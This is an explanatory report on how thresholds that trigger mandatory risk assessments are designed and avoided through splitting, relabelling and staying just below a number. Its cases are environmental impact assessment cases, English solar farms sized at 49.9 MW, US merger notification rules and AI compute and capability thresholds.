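# How Trigger Criteria for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment Are Designed and Gamed

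## What a risk-assessment trigger is and how one can be gamed

A risk-assessment trigger is the condition that makes a risk assessment, or some related duty, mandatory before a project, product or AI system goes ahead. Governments have long used triggers to decide which dams and factories need an environmental study and which mergers companies must report to competition authorities in advance. Data protection law and AI regulation now use them too, as do several AI companies' own policies. The condition can be a number of tons, a count of risk criteria, a purpose on a list or an amount of computation. A party that would rather skip the assessment has a reason to avoid meeting the condition.

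Laws use triggers because assessing every project would cost too much. Suppose an assessment costs $1 million, and 50 of the 1,000 projects started each year are dangerous. Assessing all 1,000 would cost $1 billion, or $20 million per dangerous project. If a cheap first test, such as one based on project size, selects 100 projects, 40 of them dangerous, the total falls to $100 million, or $2.5 million per dangerous project found. But 60 harmless projects are assessed unnecessarily, and 10 dangerous ones go ahead without an assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, calls these errors false positives and false negatives, and accepts that some imprecision is inevitable. Changing the trigger's threshold mostly reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

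### The choices inside a trigger

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a set value on some measure gets more scrutiny. US banking law, for example, applies more scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets. Drafting such a rule involves several separate decisions, and each affects how easily someone can get around the rule.

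The drafter has to choose what to measure. The California report sorts the possible measures for AI into properties of the developer (such as its head count), the cost of development, the model's test results, and its impact (such as the number of users). It recommends starting from the law's purpose, so a rule meant to spare start-ups would use company size and a rule meant to prevent misuse would use what the model can do. In practice, drafters often settle for something easier to count because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* explains, imperfect proxies are easier to administer and communicate, and companies can more easily predict whether the rule will cover them.

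Whether a trigger applies also depends on what its threshold covers, such as a single project or a whole company. If a company has three projects of 80 units each, none reaches a threshold of 100 units per project, but together they exceed a threshold of 100 units per company. Many laws therefore include an aggregation rule, which adds related parts, affiliates or stages together before applying the trigger.

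The regulated party itself usually decides whether a case meets the condition. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that compute-based rules in all three jurisdictions it compared relied on figures that developers reported. The California report warns that when companies alone judge whether a law covers them, the result can be "widespread null compliance", in which few companies do what the law requires and outsiders cannot tell which of the others it covered. One remedy is to give a regulator the power to designate cases. Another is a rebuttable presumption, a legal assumption that a case is covered, which at least leaves the company to show otherwise.

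A trigger's usefulness depends partly on when the developer can tell that it applies. A developer can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, but it learns the model's test results only afterwards and the number of users only after release. A duty to handle training data carefully does little good if the developer discovers after release that the duty applied.

Finally, the drafter decides what projects above the threshold must do. The requirement may be a one-page notification or a year of study, and the heavier it is, the stronger the reason to avoid it. Economists call a sudden jump in obligations a notch, and a change only in the rate at which they increase a kink. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews research on both. Most risk-assessment triggers are notches, because a project either needs the assessment or does not.

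### Five kinds of trigger

A checklist-count trigger applies when an activity meets enough of the risk criteria on a list. European data protection authorities use a list of nine criteria to decide when an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the risk assessment that Article 35 of the GDPR requires. The method can cover many kinds of risk at once, but someone has to judge whether the activity meets each criterion.

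A use-list trigger applies when a system's purpose appears on a legal list of sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit scoring. The best-known example is in the EU AI Act. The same software can be covered or not, depending on what its seller says it is for.

A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Developers can calculate a model's training compute early and with fairly little effort, but regulators can't infer from it how people will use the model.

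A capability threshold applies when tests or expert judgement indicate that a model can do something specific and dangerous, such as give real help to someone building a biological weapon. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use such thresholds in their safety frameworks. Of the five triggers, this one comes closest to measuring danger directly, but it also depends most on how well and how honestly the tests are run.

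A revenue test is based on a company's annual revenue, either alone or with another condition. It exempts small firms and uses a number that accountants already produce. Its weakness is that a small company can build a dangerous product. The California report makes this argument against company-level thresholds in general, using the Chinese developer DeepSeek as its example.

### Splitting, redefinition and threshold-hugging

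Splitting means dividing one activity into parts that each fall below the trigger. For example, a developer who wants a 160-unit site applies for two adjacent 80-unit sites. The standard defence is an aggregation rule, which counts related activities as one, but it works only as well as its definition of "related". Onji (2006), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, studied Japanese corporations that divided themselves to qualify for a small-business tax scheme. The tax code contained provisions against this, but Onji judged that firms could easily avoid them by adjusting the legal transaction.

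Redefinition means describing or labelling an activity so that it falls outside the trigger, while changing little about the activity itself. The seller of a program that ranks job applicants might call it a scheduling aid. Any rule that sorts things into categories can be gamed this way. Tax law has the same problem, and producers sometimes respond by changing the product as well as its label. *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation* (2015) discusses "tax-driven product innovation", in which the position of a legal line affects which goods producers design. Because such a product really has changed, it is not entirely clear whether this counts as redefinition.

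Threshold-hugging means sizing an activity to fall just below a numerical trigger. The developer who would have built 104 units builds 100 instead. The activity does change slightly, and the developer can report its size truthfully.

All three keep the party within the letter of the rule, or at least let it argue that it is. In open non-compliance, by contrast, a company above the threshold skips the assessment or lies about its numbers. Inspections and fines can deal with that company, but they do nothing about a project of 100 units under a rule that starts at 101.

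Lobbying differs from gaming because it changes the rule itself. A company that persuades lawmakers to raise a threshold from 100 units to 500 escapes the assessment more thoroughly than one that splits its project to stay under the threshold, but the process leaves a public record, and voters can in principle punish the lawmakers responsible. Treating lobbying as gaming would blame the trigger's design for the legislature's choice.

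A trigger can also fail when nobody is trying to avoid it, and compute thresholds are the clearest case. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, a sixteenth as much, and a model with that capability would go from well above the EU line to below it. Developers have also shifted effort from training to inference, the computation a model uses to answer, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found no existing compute regime that attaches a duty to inference compute. Both trends would have happened without any regulation. From outside, though, a developer who trains below the line because it has become efficient looks much like one who does so to avoid the rule. LawAI, commenting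 on a draft of the California report, concluded that any threshold will become obsolete and that drafters should make it quick and easy to update.

### What avoidance is worth

In the earlier example, the assessment costs 1 million dollars. Suppose it is required for projects of more than 100 units, and the developer loses 100,000 dollars in profit for each unit cut. A developer planning 104 units can avoid the assessment by cutting four, which loses 400,000 dollars in profit but leaves a net gain of 600,000 dollars. At 109 planned units, the gain from shrinking to 100 falls to 100,000 dollars. At 110 the developer breaks even, and above that it is more profitable to build at full size and pay for the assessment. Threshold-hugging is therefore profitable for projects planned at 101 to 109 units.

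Splitting follows the same logic with a different price. It pays whenever it costs less than the assessment. Say each extra part costs 300,000 dollars in duplicate permits, contracts and management. The cheapest response then depends on the planned size:

| Planned size | Shrink to 100 units | Split into parts of 100 or less | Do the assessment | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 units | $0.2 million | $0.3 million | $1 million | Shrink |
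| 109 units | $0.9 million | $0.3 million | $1 million | Split |
| 350 units | $25 million | $0.9 million | $1 million | Split |
| 450 units | $35 million | $1.2 million | $1 million | Assess |

Shrinking a project is worthwhile only near the threshold, while splitting one in this example is worthwhile up to 400 units, four times the threshold. Redefinition can be worthwhile for even larger projects, since its cost need not rise with size. If 50,000 dollars of legal advice will support the claim that a project belongs to an exempt category, the claim is worth making for a project of 102 units and for one of 10,000.

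Avoiding an assessment can also save a developer more than the fee. A developer who expects the assessment to turn up a problem that takes 2 million dollars to fix has 3 million at stake, including the fee, and will give up as many as 30 units to stay under the trigger. This matters for the errors described earlier, because the projects that slip under a gamed trigger are not a random sample of those near the line. Developers who expect an assessment to find the most expensive problems have the strongest reason to shrink their projects.

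Still, threshold-hugging does not always leave the public worse off. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, models firms that cut their output to qualify for a small-firm exemption. Their unregulated output does more harm per unit than regulated output, but they produce less, and regulated output also does some harm. Kaplow shows that the incentive to shrink can therefore be too weak as well as too strong. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, makes a similar argument about AI: a developer who trains with less computation to escape a rule will generally get a less capable, less risky model, whereas a developer can lower a model's benchmark score without much affecting what the model can do. The argument assumes that the algorithms stay the same. One useful test of any trigger is whether the easiest way to get under it also reduces the danger.

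### How researchers look for bunching

The worked example implies a pattern that can be tested with data. Suppose developers would plan ten projects at every size without the trigger, and an aggregation rule prevents them from splitting projects. Once the trigger takes effect, developers shrink all 90 projects planned at 101 to 109 units to 100. A chart of project sizes then shows a spike of 100 projects at 100 units, instead of ten, and none from 101 to 109. This pile-up is called bunching.

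A researcher sees only the sizes after the rule and has to estimate what they would have been without it. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, developed a widely used method for this using Pakistani income tax records, where tax bills jumped at certain incomes. They sorted taxpayers into narrow income bands, set aside the bands around each jump, and fitted a smooth curve to the rest. They then extended the curve across the gap to get the expected number of taxpayers in each omitted band. The number of taxpayers above that expectation just below the jump measures the bunching, and the shortfall above the jump shows where those taxpayers came from.

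Their results show that a small spike can hide a strong incentive. Just above each jump is a range of incomes where a person could earn less and take home more. With perfect information and no obstacles to adjusting, that range would be empty, but about 90 percent of the wage earners in it stayed there, as did 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed. Kleven and Waseem used these people to correct the estimate, and the same correction works on the invented projects. If half the developers cannot adjust, 45 projects move to the line instead of 90, and the stretch above it is half full. Doubling the observed 45 gives the response that would appear if every developer could adjust. Taxpayers who had filed before were less likely to be in the range just above a jump, so people seem to learn. Little bunching in a new trigger's first year therefore doesn't prove that the trigger is hard to game.

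Bunching also has innocent explanations. Lawmakers often set thresholds at round numbers, and people like round numbers too, so some projects would stop at 100 units even without the rule. Kleven and Waseem had to allow for this in their data. Comparing the data with data from before the rule helps separate out the effect of round numbers, provided nothing else changed in the meantime. Some bunching is only a matter of timing. *Buenas Notches*, an article on jumps in tax schedules, compares it to salespeople who have met their annual target and hold back further sales for the next year. Even a convincing spike doesn't show whether the parties really shrank or merely reported less. For this reason, when Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025) found such a spike among American factories in *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, they checked it against measures of actual emissions.

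The method works best for detecting threshold-hugging. Splitting is harder to detect because when a 160-unit project becomes two of 80, the parts may fall well below the threshold, and each case missing above it adds two below. Onji found Japanese corporations clustering under the tax threshold after the law changed, but that alone could not show whether firms had split or merely stopped growing. Records of which companies belonged to the same group helped distinguish the two. Onji estimated that the tax influenced the founding of 10.7 to 12.7 percent of the new group companies incorporated between July 1988 and March 1991, for a benefit of only about $10,000 to $25,000 a year each. Redefinition is also harder to detect this way, because changing a project's label usually produces no cluster on any numerical scale. Detecting it requires comparing what a project was called with what it did.

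## How environmental impact assessment dealt with split and undersized projects

The United States has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects since 1970, under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), and the European Community adopted a similar directive in 1985. Both laws let most small projects go ahead without a full study. Opponents of railways, plantations and pipelines have therefore argued in court that a large project avoided a full study because it was divided into smaller ones, and judges have had to decide what counts as one project. English solar farms provide the clearest data on projects sized just below a threshold, in this case 50 megawatts (MW). However, that threshold determines who grants consent and does not itself trigger an assessment.

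### How the two laws choose projects

The current EU directive, *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), sorts projects into two lists. States must assess everything on Annex I, which includes long-distance railway lines. Annex II covers projects that do serious harm only in some cases, such as peat extraction and the planting of new forests. Under Article 4, each state decides which Annex II projects to assess by examining them case by case or by setting thresholds or criteria, a step lawyers call screening.

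Annex III of the European Union directive lists the factors that matter in screening, which cover what the project is, where it is and what it might do. In a case against Ireland, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) summarised them as including existing land use, the capacity of local natural resources to regenerate, and the size of the affected area and population. A state should take these factors into account when it sets its thresholds. According to the directive's recitals, it should not then have to examine projects below those thresholds one by one, so a badly chosen threshold can exempt a whole class of projects from assessment.

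NEPA has no general size threshold. An agency must prepare a full study, called an environmental impact statement, for a major federal action that significantly affects the environment. Approving a private company's pipeline counts as a federal action. There are two lighter levels of review. A categorical exclusion covers a class of actions, such as routine maintenance, that an agency has already found to be normally harmless, and it involves little or no study of the individual case. An environmental assessment is a shorter document for cases where it is unclear whether the effects would be significant. It leads either to the full statement or to a finding of no significant impact, which ends the review.

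Very few actions receive a full environmental impact statement, the most thorough level of review. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office published an estimate by the White House's Council on Environmental Quality that about 95 percent of NEPA reviews were categorical exclusions, less than 5 percent were environmental assessments and less than 1 percent were full statements. The council had to estimate because most agencies did not count the lighter reviews.

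In the American system, the agency considering the approval judges whether a project's impact is significant enough to trigger an assessment. Splitting a project can still defeat such a trigger, since five small forest clearings may each look insignificant where one large clearing would not.

### Ireland's size-only thresholds

Ireland had set several of its Annex II thresholds by area alone. The European Commission challenged four of them in 1996, and the CJEU, in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), found three unlawful:

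| Activity | Irish threshold | What happened below it |
|---|---|---|
| Peat extraction | 50 hectares | No extraction project had ever had an assessment |
| New forest | 70 hectares (200 until 1996) | Planting on Pettigo Plateau, an intact blanket bog |
| Land reclamation | 100 hectares | 59 new sites, 256 hectares in all, in the Burren, a limestone landscape rich in plants and archaeology |

The court held that a state may not look at size alone, because a small project can do serious harm in the wrong place, as when planting trees on an active blanket bog destroys the bog. It suggested several thresholds that vary with a project's nature and location. It also held that a state must make sure developers cannot defeat the directive by splitting projects. Judging a threshold requires considering all the projects of that type that might be carried out in the country. If the projects below the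 threshold could together have significant effects, the state may not exempt them all in advance.

Ireland's aggregation rule for forestry counted adjacent land toward a project's size only if the same applicant had planted it in the previous three years. Pettigo Plateau covers about 2,097 hectares, so 30 developers planting 70 hectares each could in theory have covered all of it without an assessment. A single developer could have avoided assessment by waiting three years between plantings.

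Ireland objected that the Commission had not proved any actual abuse of the thresholds. The CJEU replied that the Irish law was defective as written, and that the Commission did not have to wait for harm before challenging it. The case is therefore strong authority against size-only thresholds but weak evidence that developers split projects. The Burren sites averaged a little over four hectares, which looks more like many farmers clearing their own land than one large scheme split into parts. The peat extraction at Clonfinane Bog in County Tipperary is closer to gaming. It began in 1994 on less than 50 hectares and had spread beyond 50 by 1996, when someone first raised the question of an assessment, but the court made no finding about what the operator had intended.

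The Commission lost its fourth challenge, in which it argued that intensive sheep grazing was degrading 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland. The court accepted that sheep farming had grown without restraint, but found that the Commission had not shown that keeping more sheep was a "project". Thresholds apply only to projects, so an activity outside that definition cannot meet one, however large it grows.

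Ireland also argued that an assessment can cost more than a small plot of bog will earn. Its 50-hectare threshold for peat was meant to exempt households that cut their own turf. Ireland still uses thresholds, but projects below them are no longer automatically exempt. According to its Department of Housing, every smaller project now gets at least a preliminary examination, and it needs the full assessment if the authority concludes that significant effects are likely. Ireland therefore loses much of the administrative saving that a threshold offers.

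### One project or several

In Spain's best-known case, the government was adding a second track to 13.2 km of railway on the Mediterranean coast between Las Palmas and Oropesa, with 7.64 km of new route around the town of Benicasim. It did not carry out an assessment, arguing by redefinition that a second track was not a new line. It also argued that 13.2 km between neighbouring towns could not be a line for long-distance traffic, the kind Annex I covers.

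In *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of Spain* (2004), the CJEU rejected both arguments. It found that new track can have lasting effects on wildlife, soil and landscape and produce a lot of noise, even when it runs beside old track. On length, the court treated the 13.2 km section as part of the 251 km line between Valencia and Tarragona. Otherwise a government could exempt any long railway from assessment by building it in short sections, which for this line would mean nineteen sections of 13.2 km. The court added that the authorities' good faith was irrelevant. The longer line determined which list the section fell under, but the court did not order Spain to study the rest of the line because the Commission had complained only about the 13.2 km.

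The court later took a similar view of city roads in a case about the northern section of Madrid's M30 orbital motorway, which was almost complete by then. Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment* reports that authorities cannot exempt an urban road scheme from assessment by splitting it into smaller projects.

American courts have used a more detailed test. The leading example is a 2014 ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (FERC). Between 2010 and 2013, Tennessee Gas upgraded the eastern leg of a gas pipeline that runs from Pennsylvania into New Jersey by laying wider pipe alongside the old one. It did the work as four projects, of about 130, 7, 40 and 8 miles, and FERC reviewed each one separately. For the third, the Northeast Project, FERC wrote an environmental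 assessment and made a finding of no significant impact. Environmental groups said this project alone had cleared 265 acres of forest and the four together had permanently deforested 628 acres.

The court began with a 1978 regulation that required agencies to consider "connected actions" together. Actions are connected if one triggers another, if one cannot go ahead without another, or if they are interdependent parts of a larger action that justifies them. Following an earlier case about a subway, the court also asked whether the piece under review had logical end points and whether it had "substantial independent utility", meaning that it would be worth building on its own. Finally, the court considered timing.

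FERC defended the end points by arguing that one was no more logical than another, but the court pointed out that this reasoning would let FERC approve a pipeline in one-foot sections. FERC also argued that each project had independent utility because customers had signed separate contracts for its extra capacity. But FERC's own policy made such contracts necessary, and no gas entered or left the pipeline between the sections. The company had also told FERC that the first project made the third one cheaper, and the capacity figures support this. The first project added 350,000 dekatherms a day with 130 miles of pipe, while the third added 636,000 with 40 miles, about six times as much per mile.

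Timing weighed heavily in the D.C. Circuit's decision. While FERC considered the third project, the first was under construction and applications for the other two were pending. The court said that projects separated by more time could have been independent, and gave a gap of ten years as an obvious example. A company could therefore space out its projects to avoid a combined review, though waiting would be expensive if it wanted the capacity soon.

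Tennessee Gas said it had not known at the start that it would end up replacing the whole line, and the court accepted that this might be true. The court considered what FERC should have noticed once the projects overlapped, so its ruling, like the Spanish one, does not establish that anyone split the project on purpose. The company had built all four projects by the time the court sent the case back to FERC in June 2014. Judge Brown wrote in a partial concurrence in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* that the ruling's only practical effect could now be a more thorough analysis of cumulative impacts.

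### The American rule after 2025

The basis for that ruling weakened in 2025. In February, after an executive order by President Trump, the Council on Environmental Quality announced that it would withdraw its NEPA regulations, and the withdrawal took effect in April. This ended the general federal rule on connected actions, which matters because the D.C. Circuit had insisted in 2014 that an agency must use the governing regulations to decide the scope of its review. Agencies now rely on their own procedures and on case law.

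But some of the case law is older than the regulation. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court read NEPA itself as requiring an agency to consider proposals together if they are pending at the same time and will have a cumulative effect on a region. The questions about end points and independent utility also come from judges, so they did not disappear with the regulation.

The second event was the Supreme Court's May 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. A lower court had faulted the railway regulator for not studying the extra drilling at one end and the extra refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an agency need not study the effects of projects that are separate in time or place from the one under review, and that courts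 should give agencies substantial deference in deciding how far a study should reach.

The oil wells and refineries were other companies' projects, so the case did not involve a company splitting its own project. The rule against splitting still stands, but it is probably harder to enforce. An agency can describe the next section of a pipeline as a separate project, and courts now defer more to that description, which makes it harder to challenge. Tennessee Gas's four projects would still be hard to call separate, because they were physically joined and under way at the same time. A company that left a few years between sections would have a better chance of having them treated as separate than it had in 2014.

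### Promising mitigation to stay below the trigger

A developer can also avoid the full American study by promising to reduce or offset the damage. Suppose a quarry would drain 30 acres of wetland, and the agency considers that significant. The company could move the pit so that it drains only two acres, or leave it where it is and promise to restore 30 acres elsewhere. In either case the agency may then make a finding of no significant impact, which lawyers call a mitigated finding. The D.C. Circuit accepted the practice in 1982 in *Cabinet Mountains Wilderness v. Peterson*, a case about exploratory drilling in grizzly bear habitat in Montana. The Council on Environmental Quality endorsed it in guidance in 2011.

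People disagree about whether changing a project to avoid a full environmental impact statement is evasion or the law working as intended. In *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002), the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen argued that the trigger can reduce harm even when no full statement is written, because the wish to avoid one gives agencies and developers a reason to plan less harmful projects. But he also criticised NEPA for not requiring agencies to check afterwards whether their predictions had come true. The public also loses the deeper comparison of alternatives and the greater opportunity to comment that a full statement provides.

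Opponents of the Northeast Project made a similar complaint to FERC. According to the D.C. Circuit, they said the agency had approved the pipeline without ensuring that the company would fully carry out the necessary mitigation. The 2011 guidance advised agencies to make mitigation commitments enforceable and to monitor them, but guidance does not bind agencies as a regulation does.

Some promises to reduce harm are more reliable than others. Moving the quarry pit removes most of the harm, and an inspector can easily check where the pit is. A promise to create new wetland may fail years later, after the project has already had its significant effect without the study that should have come first.

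European law lets authorities consider a developer's planned protective measures at the screening stage under one directive but not under another. Since a 2014 amendment, the environmental impact assessment directive has let developers describe the measures they will take to avoid or prevent significant effects, and an authority can rely on those measures when it decides that no assessment is necessary. The Habitats Directive, which protects important wildlife sites, has its own assessment. In *People Over Wind* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that authorities may not consider measures to avoid or reduce harm when screening for that assessment, partly because doing so could let developers circumvent the full assessment.

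### Solar farms at 49.9 megawatts

Under the Planning Act 2008, a solar farm in England of more than 50 MW counted as a nationally significant infrastructure project. A minister decided whether to approve it after a long public examination, while local councils decided on smaller farms. This threshold doesn't determine whether a farm needs environmental screening. Solar farms fall under Annex II, and English rules require screening for power installations that cover more than half a hectare. A 49.9 MW farm covers far more than that, so it needs screening just as a 51 MW farm does.

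Developers avoided the national process almost completely. Solar Energy UK, the industry's trade association, counted 174 solar farms of 49.9 MW built or in development in England, and none between 50 and 99.9 MW. Analysts at the property firm Savills, writing for IPE Real Assets, looked at 1,844 ground-mounted projects approved or awaiting a decision between 2010 and 2024. Only 12 exceeded 50 MW, and the smallest of those was 138 MW.

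This bunching is unusually clear. The range just above 50 MW was empty, unlike the ranges just above the jumps in the Pakistani tax data. Solar developers can easily adjust, because they choose the capacity at the design stage and can hit 49.9 MW exactly. It is also not a round number that they might choose anyway. In its July 2024 consultation on planning reform, the UK Government reported the same cluster in its own database. It also gave direct evidence of motive, saying that its contacts with the industry indicated that developers were under-sizing projects to avoid extra cost and delay.

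Solar farms may have shrunk less than their official capacities suggest. Since 2023, national policy has been to measure a solar farm's capacity at the inverters, which convert the panels' output to alternating current. A farm with 49.9 MW of inverters can therefore have panels with a higher total rating.

The government decided to raise the 50 MW threshold, mainly because panels had become much more efficient since 2008, so medium-sized farms now exceeded it and faced a process designed for the largest projects. The energy minister, Lord Hunt, told the House of Lords that developers were "artificially capping their capacity", which could waste land and grid connections (Hansard, *Infrastructure Planning (Onshore Wind and Solar Generation) Order 2025*, 2025). The government had first proposed 150 MW. In the consultation, 57 percent of those who answered the question agreed, but many doubted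 the case for tripling the threshold (UK Government, consultation response). The government settled on 100 MW, which matched the thresholds for onshore and offshore wind. The head of Solar Energy UK said the industry would be happy to accept 100 MW and called the shortage of planning officers a bigger concern (pv magazine, *UK planning reform targets solar development dead zone*, 2024). The new threshold took effect on 31 December 2025 (Mills & Reeve, *Solar NSIP threshold raised to 100MW*, 2026).

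The developers had complied with the rule. Ministers then openly narrowed it, partly because so many developers were keeping their projects just under the threshold. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Infrastructure Planning (Onshore Wind and Solar Generating Stations) Order 2025* (2025), an official review of the government's cost estimates, accepted that the problem was real. It noted that the government expected better-sized sites but had not estimated their value.

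The cluster may move to just below the new 100 MW threshold. If the national process remains as burdensome as before, a new gap could appear just above it, like the one under the old rule, when Savills found no project between 50 and 138 MW. Lord Hunt said that the government would monitor project sizes, which should show whether farms spread across the new range or gather at 99.9 MW. Developers might also split projects by technology. The law firm TLT noted in *An energy round up* that the draft order did not make clear whether to add together wind and solar capacity on the same site. If they are counted separately, 60 MW of solar panels beside 60 MW of wind turbines would be two local projects instead of one national project of 120 MW.

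Annex I also covers livestock farms with more than 85,000 places for broiler chickens, 60,000 for hens, 3,000 for fattening pigs or 900 for sows. There is less evidence of farms staying just below a threshold, and some of it concerns a different kind of trigger. Stacy Sneeringer and Nigel Key, in *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (2011), found signs that American livestock farms had stayed small to avoid federal water pollution rules. European farmers have less to gain from staying just below an Annex I threshold, because a farm with 84,000 broilers still falls under Annex II and may need an assessment.

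## Staying just below a number in merger notification and chip exports

American merger law and American chip export rules both use published numerical thresholds, and there is good evidence of what companies do to stay below them. Companies planning a large enough merger must notify the government and wait while officials decide whether to investigate, and sellers of powerful enough chips must apply for an export licence. Neither requirement is a risk assessment in the sense used in AI laws, but the government has changed both sets of thresholds on known dates, so researchers can compare what companies did before and after.

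### The merger threshold and the 2001 increase

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies planning a merger to tell the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait 10 to 30 days before closing the deal. The Act doesn't change which mergers are legal. Originally it exempted deals worth less than $15 million in which the smaller company had less than $10 million in assets. In February 2001 Congress raised the threshold to $50 million, and since 2005 it has risen with national income, reaching about $134 million in 2026. Deals between that figure and $535.5 million need notification only if the companies are also large enough. According to *Stealth Mergers* (2024), the exemption rests on the assumption that small mergers are unlikely to harm competition, so reviewing them would mostly add cost and delay.

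Wollmann (2019) tested that assumption in *Stealth Consolidation*, using the 2001 increase and data on American mergers from 1994 to 2011. Notifications of deals in the newly exempt range fell from an average of 1,732 a year to 5, according to Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018), and investigations fell from about 160 a year to 12.

It is harder to tell whether companies also attempted different mergers. The number of newly exempt mergers fell after 2001, from an average of 2,128 a year to 1,595, but larger mergers became rarer too. So Wollmann compared mergers within an industry, which are more likely to reduce competition, with mergers across industries. Among deals large enough to need notification both before and after 2001, the two groups followed similar trends. Among newly exempt deals, same-industry mergers rose relative to cross-industry ones after 2001,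 by an estimated 324 a year. Excluding deals above $150 million makes the comparison group more similar to the newly exempt deals and lowers the estimate to 235.

Congress changed the threshold, so the companies that merged afterward were not gaming it. Their response does show that a notification trigger can deter mergers as well as detect them. Some competitors had apparently avoided mergers that they expected officials to examine, then went ahead once examination became unlikely.

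Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepted the research design but objected that Wollmann had not shown any effect on competition, since two companies with the same industry code may sell in different cities and never compete. Wollmann later addressed this objection for kidney dialysis, where exempt mergers almost completely escaped enforcement and worsened the quality of care. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* estimates that requiring notification of every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have had a benefit of roughly $2 billion, at a cost of $10 million.

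### Deals priced below the line

Congress had chosen a round number, $50 million, as the threshold, so Wollmann did not look for bunching there. The data contain 293 deals at exactly $50 million and only seven between $49.85 million and $49.95 million. But there are also 200 deals at exactly $45 million and 142 at exactly $55 million, so much of the spike probably reflects a preference for round prices.

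From 2005 the threshold moved every year, starting at about $53 million, so later researchers could rule out round numbers as the reason deals cluster just below it. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40 percent more deals than expected just below the threshold. In a 2021 summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they explain that they used American deals from 2001 to 2019 and that the spike moved each year with the threshold. They found no spike among hotel and real estate deals, which are always exempt, and none just below the following year's threshold. A later study of nearly 10,000 deals from 2004 to 2023, described by Financial Forum (2025), found the same spike, which was stronger among private equity buyers.

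Deals just below the threshold were more likely to include an earnout, a later payment that depends on how well the acquired business does. Suppose the threshold is $101 million, and a buyer pays $90 million now and promises up to $30 million later. If the parties value that promise at $10 million, the deal is worth $100 million and needs no notification, but if they value it at $15 million, they must notify. Sellers in these deals also tended to be paid entirely in cash, and their chief executives were more likely to keep a job after the sale. Some of the bunching may therefore come from moving value into terms that do not count fully toward the price, which is closer to redefinition than to shrinking the deal.

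Kepler and colleagues also looked for harm. When direct competitors merged just below the threshold, their rivals' share prices rose more than usual. This could be because the whole industry could now charge more, but investors might also have thought the rivals would be bought next. In retail, the prices of rivals' products jumped after such deals, which is more direct evidence of harm but covers only one sector.

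Both sets of results depend on published prices, but Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* found none for 59.7 percent of more than 123,000 mergers. After 2001, deals without a published price grew nearly 50 percent relative to the rest. Officials may challenge an exempt merger if they learn of it, so the parties have a reason to stay quiet.

Wollmann recovered some of the missing prices from annual reports, in which listed American companies must state how much cash they spent on acquisitions. If a company spent $40 million and made one purchase that year, the purchase cost $40 million. Most of the missing prices were between about $10 million and $100 million, so most of these deals would have needed notification under the original law. Wollmann estimated that by ignoring them, researchers had missed more than half of the consolidation among exempt deals.

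### The rule against avoidance

American merger law has a general defence that many other triggers lack. Under a regulation known as 16 CFR 801.90, the agencies must disregard any transaction or device that the parties used for the purpose of avoiding notification, and apply the law to the substance of the deal. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), an article by lawyers at that firm, describes its enforcement as sporadic:

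| Year of suit | What the agencies objected to | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 (three suits) | Investors had a bank buy shares for them, with an agreement to transfer the shares later | $750,000 from Donald Trump, one of the three defendants |
| 1992 | Beazer bought $14.8 million of Koppers shares, just under the $15 million threshold, while a partnership it had formed bought more | $760,000 |
| 2019 | Canon paid $6.1 billion for Toshiba's medical business through options, leaving the voting shares with a shell company until after notification | $2.5 million each from Canon and Toshiba |

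All of these cases settled, so courts have had little chance to define the rule's limits. The penalties were also small. Canon and Toshiba together paid less than 0.1% of the deal price, and Toshiba had badly needed the sale proceeds before its financial year ended.

After the Canon case, FTC staff proposed testing whether the benefit that motivated a deal's structure comes from avoiding or delaying notification. In 2020 the FTC's notification office withdrew its earlier advice that a special dividend could never be an avoidance device. For example, a company worth $140 million might pay its shareholders a special dividend of $10 million in cash just before a sale, bringing the price below the threshold.

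Taken literally, the staff's test would catch a buyer who offers $133 million instead of $135 million to escape notification. HSF Kramer argues that such a price is lawful whatever the motive, because the buyer really has bought less than the threshold amount. Wollmann argues that the law forbids manipulating a deal's value to avoid notification. None of the suits in the table settles the question, since each involved a bank, partnership or shell company holding shares as well as an amount below the threshold. If HSF Kramer is right, the rule works against splitting but does little about a truthful price just below the threshold. An earnout that the parties deliberately undervalue falls somewhere between these two cases.

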